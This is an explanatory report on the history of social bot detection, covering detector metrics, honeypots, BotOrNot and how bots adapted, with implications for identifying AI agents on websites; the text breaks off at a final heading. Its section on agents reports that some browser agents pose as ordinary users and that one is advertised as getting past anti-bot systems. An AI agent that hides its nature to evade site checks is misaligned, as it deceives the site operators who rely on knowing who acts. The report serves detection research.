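# Identifying autonomous AI agents online: what the record of social bot detection shows

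## What bots and agents are, and how a detector is scored

Social bot detection means working out whether a person or software is running a social media account, based on the account's behaviour and traces. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first paper on the problem to January 2010 and classifies 236 detectors published since. Many of these detectors scored well on test data, but in use they mislabelled a good number of people and lost accuracy as the bots changed.

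Websites now face a similar question about AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that can browse, post and buy for a user. An agent may work through an ordinary browser, so a shop or forum cannot always tell it from a human user. Companies and governments are looking for ways to make agents identifiable, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists agent identity among the research areas of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. Judging whether identifiers would avoid the problems of bot detection requires understanding those problems, which takes a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

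### Social bots, cyborgs and botnets

People have used the word "bot" for very different things. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, list the crawlers that index web pages for search engines, chatbots such as the 1960s program ELIZA, and, in the security literature of the 2000s, computers taken over by malware. The older meanings still cause confusion. Some researchers on social media cite estimates that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but those estimates mostly count crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact with anyone on a social platform.

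*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a social bot broadly, as a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) uses a narrower definition, in which the account also tries to emulate people and possibly to change their behaviour. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng, 2025) still finds no universal definition. The broad definition has the advantage of requiring evidence only of automation, while the narrower one also requires evidence of pretence. The choice of definition also affects test results. If a tester counts partly automated accounts as people, a detector built to flag partial automation will be scored as raising false alarms when it flags them.

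Those half-automated accounts are called cyborgs. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical one, in which a person tweets from time to time while a widget on their desktop keeps posting headlines from a news channel. Cyborgs in the paper's sample posted more than either bots or people did. Many belonged to companies that automated their announcements and had employees answer customers.

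A botnet is a group of bots under one operator, the operator being the person or organisation that runs them. Its accounts need not follow one another or show any visible link. They do tend to resemble each other, as Cresci, Yang and colleagues point out, because one operator made them for one purpose. (In computer security the same word means a network of hijacked machines.)

Public discussion of bots tends to run together three properties that an account can have separately.

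- **Automated.** The Twitter account @big_ben_clock tweeted every hour in imitation of the London bell. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, use it as their standard case of a simple bot that misleads nobody and does no damage.
- **Deceptive.** The Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted pro-Russian material under invented profiles. People wrote those posts, so a flawless detector of automation would have passed every one of them.
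- **Harmful.** Crude spam bots publish floods of nearly identical messages. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, remark that a human reader sees at once what they are. They are a nuisance without being a disguise.

Bots can also cause harm that their makers did not intend. After the Boston Marathon bombing, bots that retweeted posts indiscriminately helped spread false reports.

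Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed 103 papers and proposed sorting bots by how closely the account imitates a person and, independently, by what its operator intends. Earthquake-warning bots and customer-service chatbots are both well-meant, but the chatbots imitate people closely and the warning bots don't imitate them at all. Most of the papers dealt with malicious bots, which matters when applying their results to agents.

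### AI agents

The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals and adapting to changing input. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed something they could check product by product, and required four properties of the 30 agents they documented:

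- autonomy, meaning that the system does most of a task without continuous input from the user;
- goal complexity, meaning that it breaks a high-level objective into steps (in practice, that it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own);
- interaction with its environment, so that it changes things and does more than converse;
- generality, meaning that it copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

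@big_ben_clock meets almost no part of this definition, because it followed a timetable and had one function. A plain chatbot falls short for a different reason, because it deals only with its user, while an agent acts directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking website (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). The categories can overlap, since an AI agent that runs a social media account is also a social bot.

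Chan and colleagues also distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is the agent as it runs for one user, with its own history, memory and set of tools. Two instances of the same product can behave quite differently, and a website's operator may have good reason to allow one and block the other.

### Detection, identification and attribution

Suppose an online shop receives forty orders in a minute for the same scarce concert ticket. Detection is working out from timing, mouse movements or other traces whether software placed the orders. Identification is working out which particular agent placed them, so that the shop can recognise it next time or look up its properties. Attribution is finding the person or company responsible, which the shop will want to do if the orders turn out to be fraudulent.

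Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A detector can correctly flag a thousand accounts without identifying who runs them. A bank that has checked its customer's identity can attribute a transfer to the account holder by default, but it may not know whether the customer or the customer's agent started the transfer.

Chan and colleagues compare linking agents to responsible parties with the licence plates and registries that link cars to drivers. The plate distinguishes one car from another, and its registry entry leads to a person. They similarly distinguish an agent ID, which identifies an agent instance and has information attached, from what they call identity binding, which ties the agent or its actions to a legal person. Binding need not make anyone's name public, because an intermediary could hold the name and release it only for, say, legal action.

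The research on social bots is overwhelmingly about detection, and so are the measures that researchers use to score it.

### Scoring a detector

A typical detector is a classifier, a program that computes a score from measurable properties of an account, called features, such as posts per day. Whoever uses it picks a threshold and treats every account that scores above it as a bot. To test the classifier, researchers need accounts with labels that they take as correct, called the "ground truth". Often these labels are the judgements of people who read through the accounts.

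Each account in the test then falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a bot that the detector flags, and a false negative is a bot that it misses. A false positive is a person whom it flags, and a true negative is a person whom it leaves alone. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, give the standard formulas, which in terms of bots and people are:

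- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of flagged accounts that are bots;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of all bots that the detector flags;
- false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives), the share of all people whom it wrongly flags.

A false-positive rate of 10% means that the detector wrongly flags one person in ten as a bot. This is easily confused with the share of flagged accounts that belong to people, which can be much higher. Accuracy, the share of all accounts labelled correctly, is not useful when bots are rare, because if 1% of accounts are bots, a program that labels every account human is 99% accurate.

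All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Botometer, a widely used detector from Indiana University, gives scores that can be expressed between 0 and 1, and published studies have used thresholds of 0.43 and 0.76. Papers therefore often report the ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

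Suppose a detector that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people is run on two populations of 100,000 accounts. The populations differ only in their base rate, the share of accounts that are bots.

| | 15% bots | 1% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in the population | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| People in the population | 85,000 | 99,000 |
| Bots flagged (80%) | 12,000 | 800 |
| People flagged (10%) | 8,500 | 9,900 |
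| Precision | about 59% | about 7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the right-hand one it flags about twelve people for every bot, because there are so many more people for it to be wrong about. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to the event "the detector flagged this account". The numerator is the share of all accounts that are flagged bots, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, whether bot or human. The formula can also be solved for the false-positive rate a detector needs. If 1% of accounts are bots and recall stays at 80%, the false-positive rate has to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half of the flagged accounts to be bots. For 90% of them to be bots, it has to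 fall to about 0.09%, which means wrongly flagging roughly one person in 1,100.

A stricter threshold does not necessarily raise precision, because it usually misses more bots as well. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on accounts whose nature was mostly obvious, such as members of parliament and self-declared bots, and resampled them into a population of 100,000 with 15% bots. At the high threshold of 0.76, precision was 59%, the same as in the left-hand column above, but recall was only 20%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. The threshold had cut both rates by a factor of about four, so precision stayed the same, because it depends on the ratio between them.

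The same study shows why the ROC-AUC can mislead a reader who wants to know how far to trust a flag. Bots made up 40% of the original test accounts. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reduced the share to 15%, the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.85, while a summary of precision across all thresholds dropped from 0.77 to 0.50. They recommend precision and recall for this reason. Richardson and colleagues, who work on imbalanced data in biology, reject the common advice that the ROC curve is unsuitable when positives are rare. They consider it an advantage that the curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because it then measures the classifier rather than the dataset it was tested on. Both positions seem right for different purposes. The ROC-AUC is a fair way to compare two detectors, at least when their ROC curves don't cross. Somebody about to suspend accounts needs to know the detector's precision in the population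 at hand, which the ROC-AUC doesn't measure.

The base rate is rarely known. Botometer's developers adopted a rate of 15% for the version that Yang and colleagues describe. This was the top of a published estimate of 9–15% for active Twitter accounts, and they add that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher figure. Cresci's review cites a 2019 finding that 71% of the Twitter users who mentioned trending US stocks were probably bots. In a population like that, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 95%. But estimates of the base rate usually come from detectors, so a detector's errors can make the estimated base rate wrong too.

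### From bots to agents

Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of default disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents. Seven publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and one of these, ChatGPT Agent, also signs its requests cryptographically. Six present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local internet connection. A site has to rely on detection to identify these, and the arithmetic is the same as for bots. If 1% of a shop's visitors are agents, the detector in the table will stop about twelve human customers for each agent it stops.

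Bots and agents are less alike in their operators' motives. Researchers mostly looked for bots that posed as people, because undisguised bots were easy to find, and the operators of disguised bots had strong reasons to stay hidden. Many agents, by contrast, act openly for real customers, such as by ordering their groceries, and are sold by identifiable companies. Such a company might be willing to identify its agents if websites gave them access in return.

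The company behind an agent might also expect sites to block it if it identified itself. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants fetching content for a user "work just like a human assistant", and another product, Browser Use, is advertised as getting past anti-bot systems. So some agents conceal what they are, though often while running an ordinary errand for a paying customer. This changes the value of a correct detection for a shop. A platform that catches a disguised spam bot knows what to do with it, but a shop that catches an agent may not, because the agent may be acting for a customer.

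## 2010 to 2017: account features and the first general bot score

Early detectors mostly examined one account at a time. Developers gathered labelled accounts, measured properties of each, and trained a standard classification algorithm to separate bots from people. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, this method assumed that bots and people are clearly separable, and that each malicious account has its own features that distinguish it from legitimate ones. It also required known malicious accounts, which the first researchers collected by luring them.

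### Honeypots

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers so that its owner can study them. *Uncovering Social Spammers* (Lee, Caverlee and Webb, 2010) applied the idea to social networks, using 51 decoy profiles on MySpace, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C. Between October 2007 and January 2008, the decoys received unsolicited friend requests from 1,570 profiles, all of which were recorded. Many of these profiles were crude. One group shared the headline "Hey its winnie", though none of its profiles had the name Winnie, and 57% of the harvested profiles had copied their self-description from another profile. A similar set of decoys on Twitter collected 500 accounts in August and September 2009.

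The researchers then trained classifiers on samples of these accounts and on legitimate accounts that they had labelled by hand. The best MySpace classifier labelled 99.2% of profiles correctly, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The best Twitter classifier, which separated spammers, promoters and legitimate users, had an accuracy of 89.0%.

Performance was lower on accounts that had never contacted a honeypot. In samples of 43,000 MySpace profiles, the classifier flagged about 30 at a time, and at best about 70% of those turned out to be spam. Lee and colleagues attributed this to timing, because their honeypots dated from 2007 and the large MySpace collection mostly from 2006, when spammers may not yet have used the same tricks. This is an early case of drift, a difference between the accounts a detector was trained on and those it is used on, although here the training accounts were the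 newer ones. On Twitter, precision started at 75% and rose to 82% as inspectors added newly confirmed spammers to the training data. The inspectors checked only flagged accounts, so the test could not measure recall.

In a larger study on Twitter, *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011), Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 honeypots for seven months and caught about 36,000 accounts, which they called "content polluters". The honeypots followed one another and posted four types of tweets to each other (*Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace*, 2020). The researchers reasoned that an ordinary user would have no reason to follow accounts that posted random messages. Twitter eventually suspended 23% of the polluters left after duplicates were removed, on average 18 days after a honeypot caught them. For the legitimate group, the researchers took a random sample of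 users and kept those still active and unsuspended three months later.

This produced tens of thousands of labels without anyone having to read each account. But neither label recorded whether an account was automated. A polluter was an account that had followed a honeypot, and a legitimate user was one that Twitter had not suspended. *Hunting for Spammers* (2015) adds that harmless users may follow a honeypot hoping it will follow them back, and that honeypots miss any spammer who doesn't actively follow people. In the earlier Twitter test, only about 20% of the accounts the classifier flagged as spammers were bots posting through Twitter's programming interface.

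### Posting rhythm and bought followers

Chu and colleagues wanted to detect automation itself. They measured more than 500,000 Twitter accounts and built a classifier that labeled accounts as human, bot or cyborg. One component analyzed the timing of an account's tweets, another their content, and a third the account's properties. A final component, the decision maker, combined the results.

The timing component relied on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In its simplest form, one sorts the gaps between an account's tweets into bins by length and computes

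*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of gaps in bin *i*. An account that tweets exactly once an hour has all its gaps in one bin, so *H* is 0. If the gaps spread evenly over eight bins, *H* is 3 bits. A program on a timer tends towards the low end, and a person, who tweets in bursts and then goes to lunch, towards the high end. The third category allowed for accounts that mix the two, but most of the detectors that followed went back to a binary answer.

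Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015) bought the bots they studied in *Fame for sale*. In April 2013 they ordered 3,000 fake followers, accounts that exist to inflate somebody's follower count, from three websites at $13 to $19 per thousand. Two of the sellers delivered more than they had promised, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts almost immediately, which left 3,351. The comparison group was 1,950 people, made up of 469 volunteers who had each solved a CAPTCHA and 1,481 Italians tweeting about the 2013 election whose accounts two sociologists had checked by hand.

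Rules of thumb from bloggers and marketing firms, such as flagging an account that follows 50 times as many accounts as follow it, mostly failed on this dataset. Classifiers that used features from academic work on spam did well, but some of those features took a long time to collect because Twitter limited how fast anyone could download data. Under the published limits, downloading the profiles of a politician's 100,000 followers would have taken less than an hour and a half. Downloading those followers' tweets would have taken at least six days, and downloading the lists of whom they followed and who followed them would have taken at least 139 days.

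Cresci and colleagues therefore built a classifier from 19 features that needed only the profile. These included the account's age, its number of tweets, whether it had a picture, and the number of accounts it followed divided by the square of its number of followers. The classifier was 98.7% accurate in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Using all the features, including those that required collecting more than the profile, raised accuracy only to 99.4%.

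The task was easy, though, because the people in the dataset had posted about 1,350 tweets each on average and the fake followers about 60. In a harder test, the researchers mixed 1,401 other bought accounts with 1,500 randomly chosen followers of Barack Obama. Recall was 97.5% and precision 88.9%, which implies that the classifier flagged about 11% of the sampled Obama followers. With the same error rates, precision would be about 31% in a population where 5% of followers were fake. The true figure might be higher, because the researchers had labelled all the sampled Obama followers as people without checking them, and some of those flagged may have been fake.

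The study also found that fake followers post links much less often than spammers do, which makes it harder to build a detector for bots in general. Earlier work had found that spammers put links in an unusually large share of their tweets. Among the fake followers, 72% put links in fewer than 5% of their tweets, compared with 14% of the people. Either a high or a very low share of links therefore suggests a bot, depending on the kind of bot.

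### The DARPA challenge

In early 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested detectors at a realistic base rate. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams had four weeks to find "influence bots", which try to shift opinion on a topic, in a replay of recorded Twitter data. The data came from a separate contest in which teams had run bots to counter anti-vaccine activists, and contained 7,038 accounts and about four million tweets. Only 39 of the accounts, or 0.55%, were influence bots, and the detection teams did not know how many there were.

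Teams earned a point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also earned an extra point for each day left.

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Precision | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 98% | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 100% | 45 |
| Indiana University | 39 | 7 | 85% | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 91% | 43 |
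| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 81% | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 40% | 24 |

Georgia Tech's 56 mistakes gave it a false-positive rate of only 0.8%, yet more than half of the accounts it named as bots belonged to people. The other teams had rates of about 0.1% or less, far lower than any of the classifiers above. Those rates took a good deal of human work to achieve, and the three best-placed teams all found machine learning insufficient on its own because they had too little training data.

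Sentimetrix, a company that Subrahmanian co-founded, found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. The teams' clues at this stage included stock photographs, sentences that read like the output of the chatbot ELIZA, and mismatches such as a picture of an elderly bearded man on an account called MaryJones17. Sentimetrix then looked for accounts that resembled or were linked to these four, and found another 25. It now had enough examples to train a classifier, which found the last ten.

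Detecting bots was easier in the contest than it would be in ordinary use. A web server immediately confirmed or rejected every guess, so the teams gained reliable labels as they worked. The bots also came from a small number of makers. When the Indiana team measured how similar the bots were to one another, it found two clusters, which matched two of the teams that had built them. The winners' middle step worked because of this similarity and did not require each bot to look different from a person on its own, as most detectors of the time did.

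### How BotOrNot computed its score

In May 2014, the Indiana group opened its own detector to the public. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the website, where anyone could enter the name of a Twitter account and receive a score. People used it about 18,000 times in its first eight months, and it had passed a million requests by early 2016. The group later renamed it Botometer.

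BotOrNot downloaded up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned the account. From these it computed more than 1,000 features in six classes. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150 of them.

| Class | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | the account's own settings and counts | number of digits in the screen name |
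| Friends | accounts that it retweets or mentions, or that retweet or mention it | share of them that still have the default profile and picture |
| Network | patterns of retweets, mentions and shared hashtags | density of the retweet network |
| Timing | when the account posts | time between consecutive tweets |
| Content | words and grammar | proportion of verbs in a tweet |
| Sentiment | emotional tone | happiness score of the words used |

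The list is long partly because many entries cover several features each. For example, the program summarized the distribution of times between tweets with eight numbers: minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy.

A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, turned the features into a score. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the account less than 90 days old?". To grow a tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the labelled accounts. It then considers a few randomly chosen features and picks the question that best separates bots from people. It splits each resulting group in the same way until the groups are nearly all bots or nearly all people, or are too small to split.

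In the version that Varol and colleagues used, "best" meant the largest drop in Gini impurity, which for a group with a share *p* of bots is

*G* = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)².

A group of 50 bots and 50 people has an impurity of 0.5. If a question splits it into one group of 40 bots and 10 people and another of 10 bots and 40 people, each has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. The question has lowered the impurity by 0.18, and the algorithm selects it over any question that lowers it less. Because each tree is trained on different accounts and features, the trees' errors differ, and combining the trees averages out some of them. The forest had 100 trees. Each tree in effect classified a new account as a bot or a person, and the more trees classified it as a bot, the closer its score was to 1.

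BotOrNot trained seven such forests, one for each class of features and one for all of them together. Its website showed the results as percentages, which made it easy to misread a score of 70% as a 70% chance that the account was a bot. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer warn against this in *Botometer 101* (2022). A score of 0.7 means that an account is more bot-like than one that scores 0.3. Converting the score into a probability also requires the base rate, the proportion of all accounts that are bots. BotOrNot's training data had roughly equal numbers of bots and people, which did not reflect the base rate on Twitter. Later versions displayed the score on a scale from 0 to 5 to discourage the misreading, and gave a separate probability that accounted for an estimated base rate.

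### Old labels and an AUC of 0.95

BotOrNot took its training labels from the study that ran 60 Twitter honeypots. After downloading the accounts' tweets, Davis and colleagues had data on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people. They call the 15,000 "manually verified social bots", but the honeypot study had labelled them as content polluters because they had followed a decoy. Some may well have been people who spammed by hand, in which case BotOrNot learned to recognise a mixture of automation and spam.

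In cross-validation on these accounts, the random forest reached an AUC of 0.95. Davis and colleagues warned that this probably overestimated current performance because the training data was old. The honeypots had stopped running in August 2010, almost four years before the launch.

Varol and colleagues then measured the overestimate. For three months from October 2015, they monitored about a tenth of all public tweets and identified some 14 million active English-language accounts. They scored all the accounts with the honeypot-trained detector, drew 300 at random from each tenth of the score range, and had four volunteers judge the resulting 3,000 as human, bot or undecided. The detector's AUC on these accounts was 0.85, meaning that it gave the person a higher bot score than the bot in about 15% of bot-and-person pairs, up from about 5%. The decline came from the bots' scores, which were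 typically about 0.9 in the honeypot data and about 0.6 in the newer data. People typically scored about 0.1 in both.

Retraining on both datasets brought the AUC back to 0.94, but part of that gain came from including the old, easier bots in the test accounts. A detector trained and tested on the new accounts alone reached 0.89, which is probably a better guide to how well it could detect the bots of 2015.

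The new labels also had problems. The volunteers spent about 35 seconds on each account and worked from examples, without fixed rules. Two volunteers judging the same account agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.41. The detector agreed with the volunteers slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so when it disagreed with a volunteer, it was hard to tell which was wrong.

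### The estimate that 9–15% of accounts were bots

Varol and colleagues also used the 14 million accounts to estimate how common bots were. They trained versions of the detector on old labels, new labels and mixtures of the two. For each version, they chose the threshold that was most accurate on labelled accounts and counted how many of the 14 million accounts scored above it. The version trained only on honeypot data classified 9% of accounts as bots. Versions trained only on the new labels classified up to 15% as bots, and those trained on mixtures fell in between.

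The estimate covers only accounts that tweeted in English, had posted at least 200 tweets in total, and averaged about one a day during the three months. These criteria exclude people who mainly read Twitter, but a news feed that posts on a timer would easily meet them. The estimate's range shows how much the result changes with the training labels, and is not a statistical margin of error. Twitter's own estimate, in a 2014 filing to the US financial regulator, was 5–8.5% of its user base.

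Varol and colleagues considered even 15% conservative, because sophisticated bots might have fooled the volunteers. But people wrongly flagged as bots raise the count. The share of accounts flagged equals the true share of bots only if the detector wrongly flags as many people as it misses bots. On the labelled accounts, they measured a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 11%. If those rates had held across the 14 million accounts, the detector would have flagged 15% of them even if none were bots.

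They probably didn't hold, because the labelled sample deliberately took as many accounts from the doubtful middle of the scale as from the clear-cut ends. But when the researchers weighted the honeypot-trained detector's results to match the whole population, its accuracy was still only 86%, and a 14% error rate is about as large as the share of bots they were trying to measure. The estimate seems to be reasonable evidence that bots were neither negligible nor a majority among active accounts, but too uncertain to support much more. It nonetheless became a standard figure, until critics such as Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argued that studies relying on Botometer had been counting false positives.

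### What it costs an operator to change a feature

A detector built on account features works only as long as operators find those features too hard to change. Some classes of features are much harder to change than others.

**Profile** features are mostly the easiest to fake. An operator can add a picture, a biography or a screen name without digits in a minute, or have a script do it. In 2013, an operator could buy a thousand followers for the price of a meal. Account age is harder to fake, since an operator has to wait or buy an old account. Yet when Varol and colleagues trained a BotOrNot detector on each class of features alone, profile features did best, with content features close behind, and both reached an AUC above 0.9.

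**Timing** can be disguised with a few lines of code that add random delays and a pause at night. *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015) reports that sophisticated spam programs already imitated the daily cycle of human activity. However, an account that keeps human hours at a human pace posts less. The operators caught by the 60 honeypots seem to have accepted this limit. Their accounts averaged only four tweets a day, but each followed more than 2,000 others on average, since a spammer still has to reach an audience.

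An operator with something to sell can't easily change a bot's content. Lee, Caverlee and Webb considered the text of a MySpace profile the hardest feature for a spammer to vary, because it contained the sales pitch. Spammers could dilute the pitch, and some on Twitter scattered harmless tweets among the advertisements, but they still had to include it to sell anything. Detectors lose this advantage when a bot has no message to deliver. A fake follower can post nothing, or copy a stranger's tweets, and still provide what its customer paid for.

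Changing **sentiment** similarly works against the purpose of a bot that promotes an opinion. Some of the pro-vaccination bots in the DARPA challenge still posted anti-vaccine messages for the first part of the campaign, to win the trust of the people they wanted to reach. Their later switch to pro-vaccine messages helped Sentimetrix spot them.

**Friends and network** features depend partly on what other accounts do, which an operator can't edit directly. An operator can have its bots retweet each other, but then each bot's friends also look like bots. Cresci and colleagues found that the most informative feature for detecting fake followers was the share of the accounts a user follows that follow the user back. Removing it lowered the accuracy of one of their simpler classifiers from 98.2% to 93.3%. They considered this feature inherently harder to evade than anything in the profile.

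However, real people will sometimes accept friend requests from bots. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, ran 102 automated accounts with invented profiles on Facebook for eight weeks. About one in five strangers accepted their friend requests. The bots then sent requests to the friends of those who had accepted, and about three in five of these accepted, rising to 80% among people who shared many friends with the bot. Facebook blocked 20 of the accounts. The researchers attributed this to user reports, because they saw no sign that Facebook's automated defences had detected the operation. An operator could therefore build a believable set of friends within weeks, while losing a moderate number of accounts.

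An operator also didn't have to change every feature of a bot's behavior. Many of BotOrNot's features overlapped, and Varol and colleagues found that the ten best were enough for an AUC of 0.9. Because the service was public, operators could submit their own bots and adjust them until the score fell. *Social Bots* (2017) reports a similar check, in which researchers submitted their own bots to BotOrNot and none scored high enough overall to be identified as a bot. Tweeting in German may have helped these bots, since BotOrNot's language features were designed for English.

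## 2011 to 2019: bots adapt, and detectors turn to groups

### Three waves of bots

Operators had good reason to change whatever gave their bots away, and *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* divides social bots into three waves. Until about 2011, most were simple accounts with few followers, few posts and obvious signs of automation. Second-wave bots had more connections and no longer posted the same message over and over. Third-wave bots, which according to the review emerged in 2016, looked much like ordinary users when examined one at a time.

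The review's main example of a detector that stopped working is a classifier for the second wave. In *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013), Chao Yang (not the Yang who worked on Botometer), Harkreader and Gu collected almost 500,000 Twitter accounts and identified 2,060 spammers among them, all of which had posted links to malicious websites. They rebuilt four published detectors, including Lee and colleagues' honeypot-based one, and ran them on these accounts. The best missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst about 40%. They then added ten features, some of which described an account's neighbours in the network, and caught 85% with fewer false positives. They also rated 24 features by how well each would withstand evasion, and put 16 in the lowest of three classes.

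In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) rebuilt this classifier, trained it on its original data and tested it on two groups of third-wave bots. It flagged 17% of the bots in one group and 41% in the other, but it also wrongly flagged about 14–15% of the people, so it was hardly more likely to flag a bot from the first group than a person.

Some of this decline may reflect a difference in the kind of bot rather than adaptation. Chao Yang's group had deliberately left out advertisers unless they linked to malicious sites, whereas the newer bots promoted a politician and products on Amazon. The test can't separate the effect of the kind of bot from that of its generation. It also gives no evidence that the makers of the newer bots knew of the classifier.

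### The 2017 study of new spambots

Cresci and colleagues found one group of bots during the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, in which a runner-up had hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, but whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with the bots and never got a reply. A second group promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and a third advertised products on Amazon. Both mixed their advertising with harmless tweets.

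The researchers labelled each account by comparing it with all the others and looking for common behaviour, instead of judging it alone. By this test, about half of the candidate's retweeters were bots, as were 94.5% of the accounts that tweeted the app's hashtag and 89% of those that tweeted suspicious Amazon links. According to *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), two graduate students labelled the retweeters and the Amazon accounts. They agreed closely about the retweeters (Cohen's kappa of 0.82) but much less about the Amazon accounts (0.35). For the human sample, the researchers sent simple questions to random Twitter users and kept the 3,474 who answered.

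They then checked how many accounts in each group Twitter had suspended over several years.

| Group | Accounts | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,474 | 6 (under 1%) |
| Newer: candidate's retweeters | 994 | 46 (5%) |
| Newer: app promoters | 3,457 | 134 (4%) |
| Newer: Amazon advertisers | 467 | 0 |
| Older: Chao Yang's training set | 1,000 | 86 (9%) |
| Older: bots posting scam links | 100 | 99 (99%) |
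| Older: bought fake followers | 3,351 | 2,462 (73%) |

The review summarises these results by saying that Twitter removed 5% of newer bots and 60% of older ones. The 60% averages very different groups, and most of it comes from the fake followers. Chao Yang's spammers, which mostly dated from 2009, had survived almost as well as the newer bots. "Newer" also refers to a bot's design more than its age. The scam bots dated from 2014 on average, while the Amazon advertisers dated from 2011. Simple and sophisticated bots evidently operated at the same time, and Twitter mostly caught the simple ones.

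People also failed to recognise most of the newer bots. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues had proposed using crowds of people to detect bots, because human intuition might keep up as attackers changed their methods. Cresci and colleagues tested this with 247 paid contributors from 42 countries, who classified 4,428 accounts. At least three contributors judged each account, and the majority decided. The contributors recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones, and correctly classified 92% of the human-run accounts.

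The 91% probably overstates how well people spot older bots. The older bots in this test posted job offers repeatedly, and the researchers kept only contributors who had passed a screening test that included other older bots. Even these contributors mistook about three in four of the newer bots for humans, and 8% of the humans for bots. At those error rates, if 15% of a population were newer bots, only about a third of the accounts they flagged would be bots.

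But some of the newer bots were easier to detect than others. Contributors recognised 8% of the candidate's retweeters and 51% of the Amazon advertisers. BotOrNot's recall differed even more, at 21% for the retweeters and 95% for the advertisers. The claim that detectors of single accounts had stopped working is therefore well supported for the Rome retweeters, but much less so for the third wave as a whole.

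### Two assumptions that adaptation breaks

Most machine learning assumes that the data a model is used on resemble its training data, and that nobody is trying to deceive it. The review calls these assumptions stationarity and neutrality. They can fail separately. If millions of people start using a new app that posts on their behalf, the data change even though nobody is trying to deceive the detector. When bot operators do try to deceive it, its mistakes also stop being random, because operators keep using whatever evades detection.

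This can happen even if no operator understands the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of one type of bot and 10% of another, and operators start with 900 bots of the first type and 100 of the second. The first sweep removes 820 of the 1,000 bots, a recall of 82%, and leaves 90 of each type. If the operators replace their losses with copies of the survivors, the next 1,000 bots are half of each type and recall falls to 50%. After another round, nine in ten bots are of the second type and recall is 18%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

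Retraining would help in this example, but only after somebody had found and labelled enough of the bots the detector was missing. The review describes the whole field as reactive in this sense. Researchers noticed a new kind of bot, collected examples and built a detector, and the bots operated more or less freely in the meantime.

Duo Labs, a security company's research team, uncovered a three-tier network of at least 15,000 accounts that spread a cryptocurrency scam. The bots changed over time to evade detection, but once the researchers had found a few, they could follow the connections to others.

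### Evidence that only a group leaves

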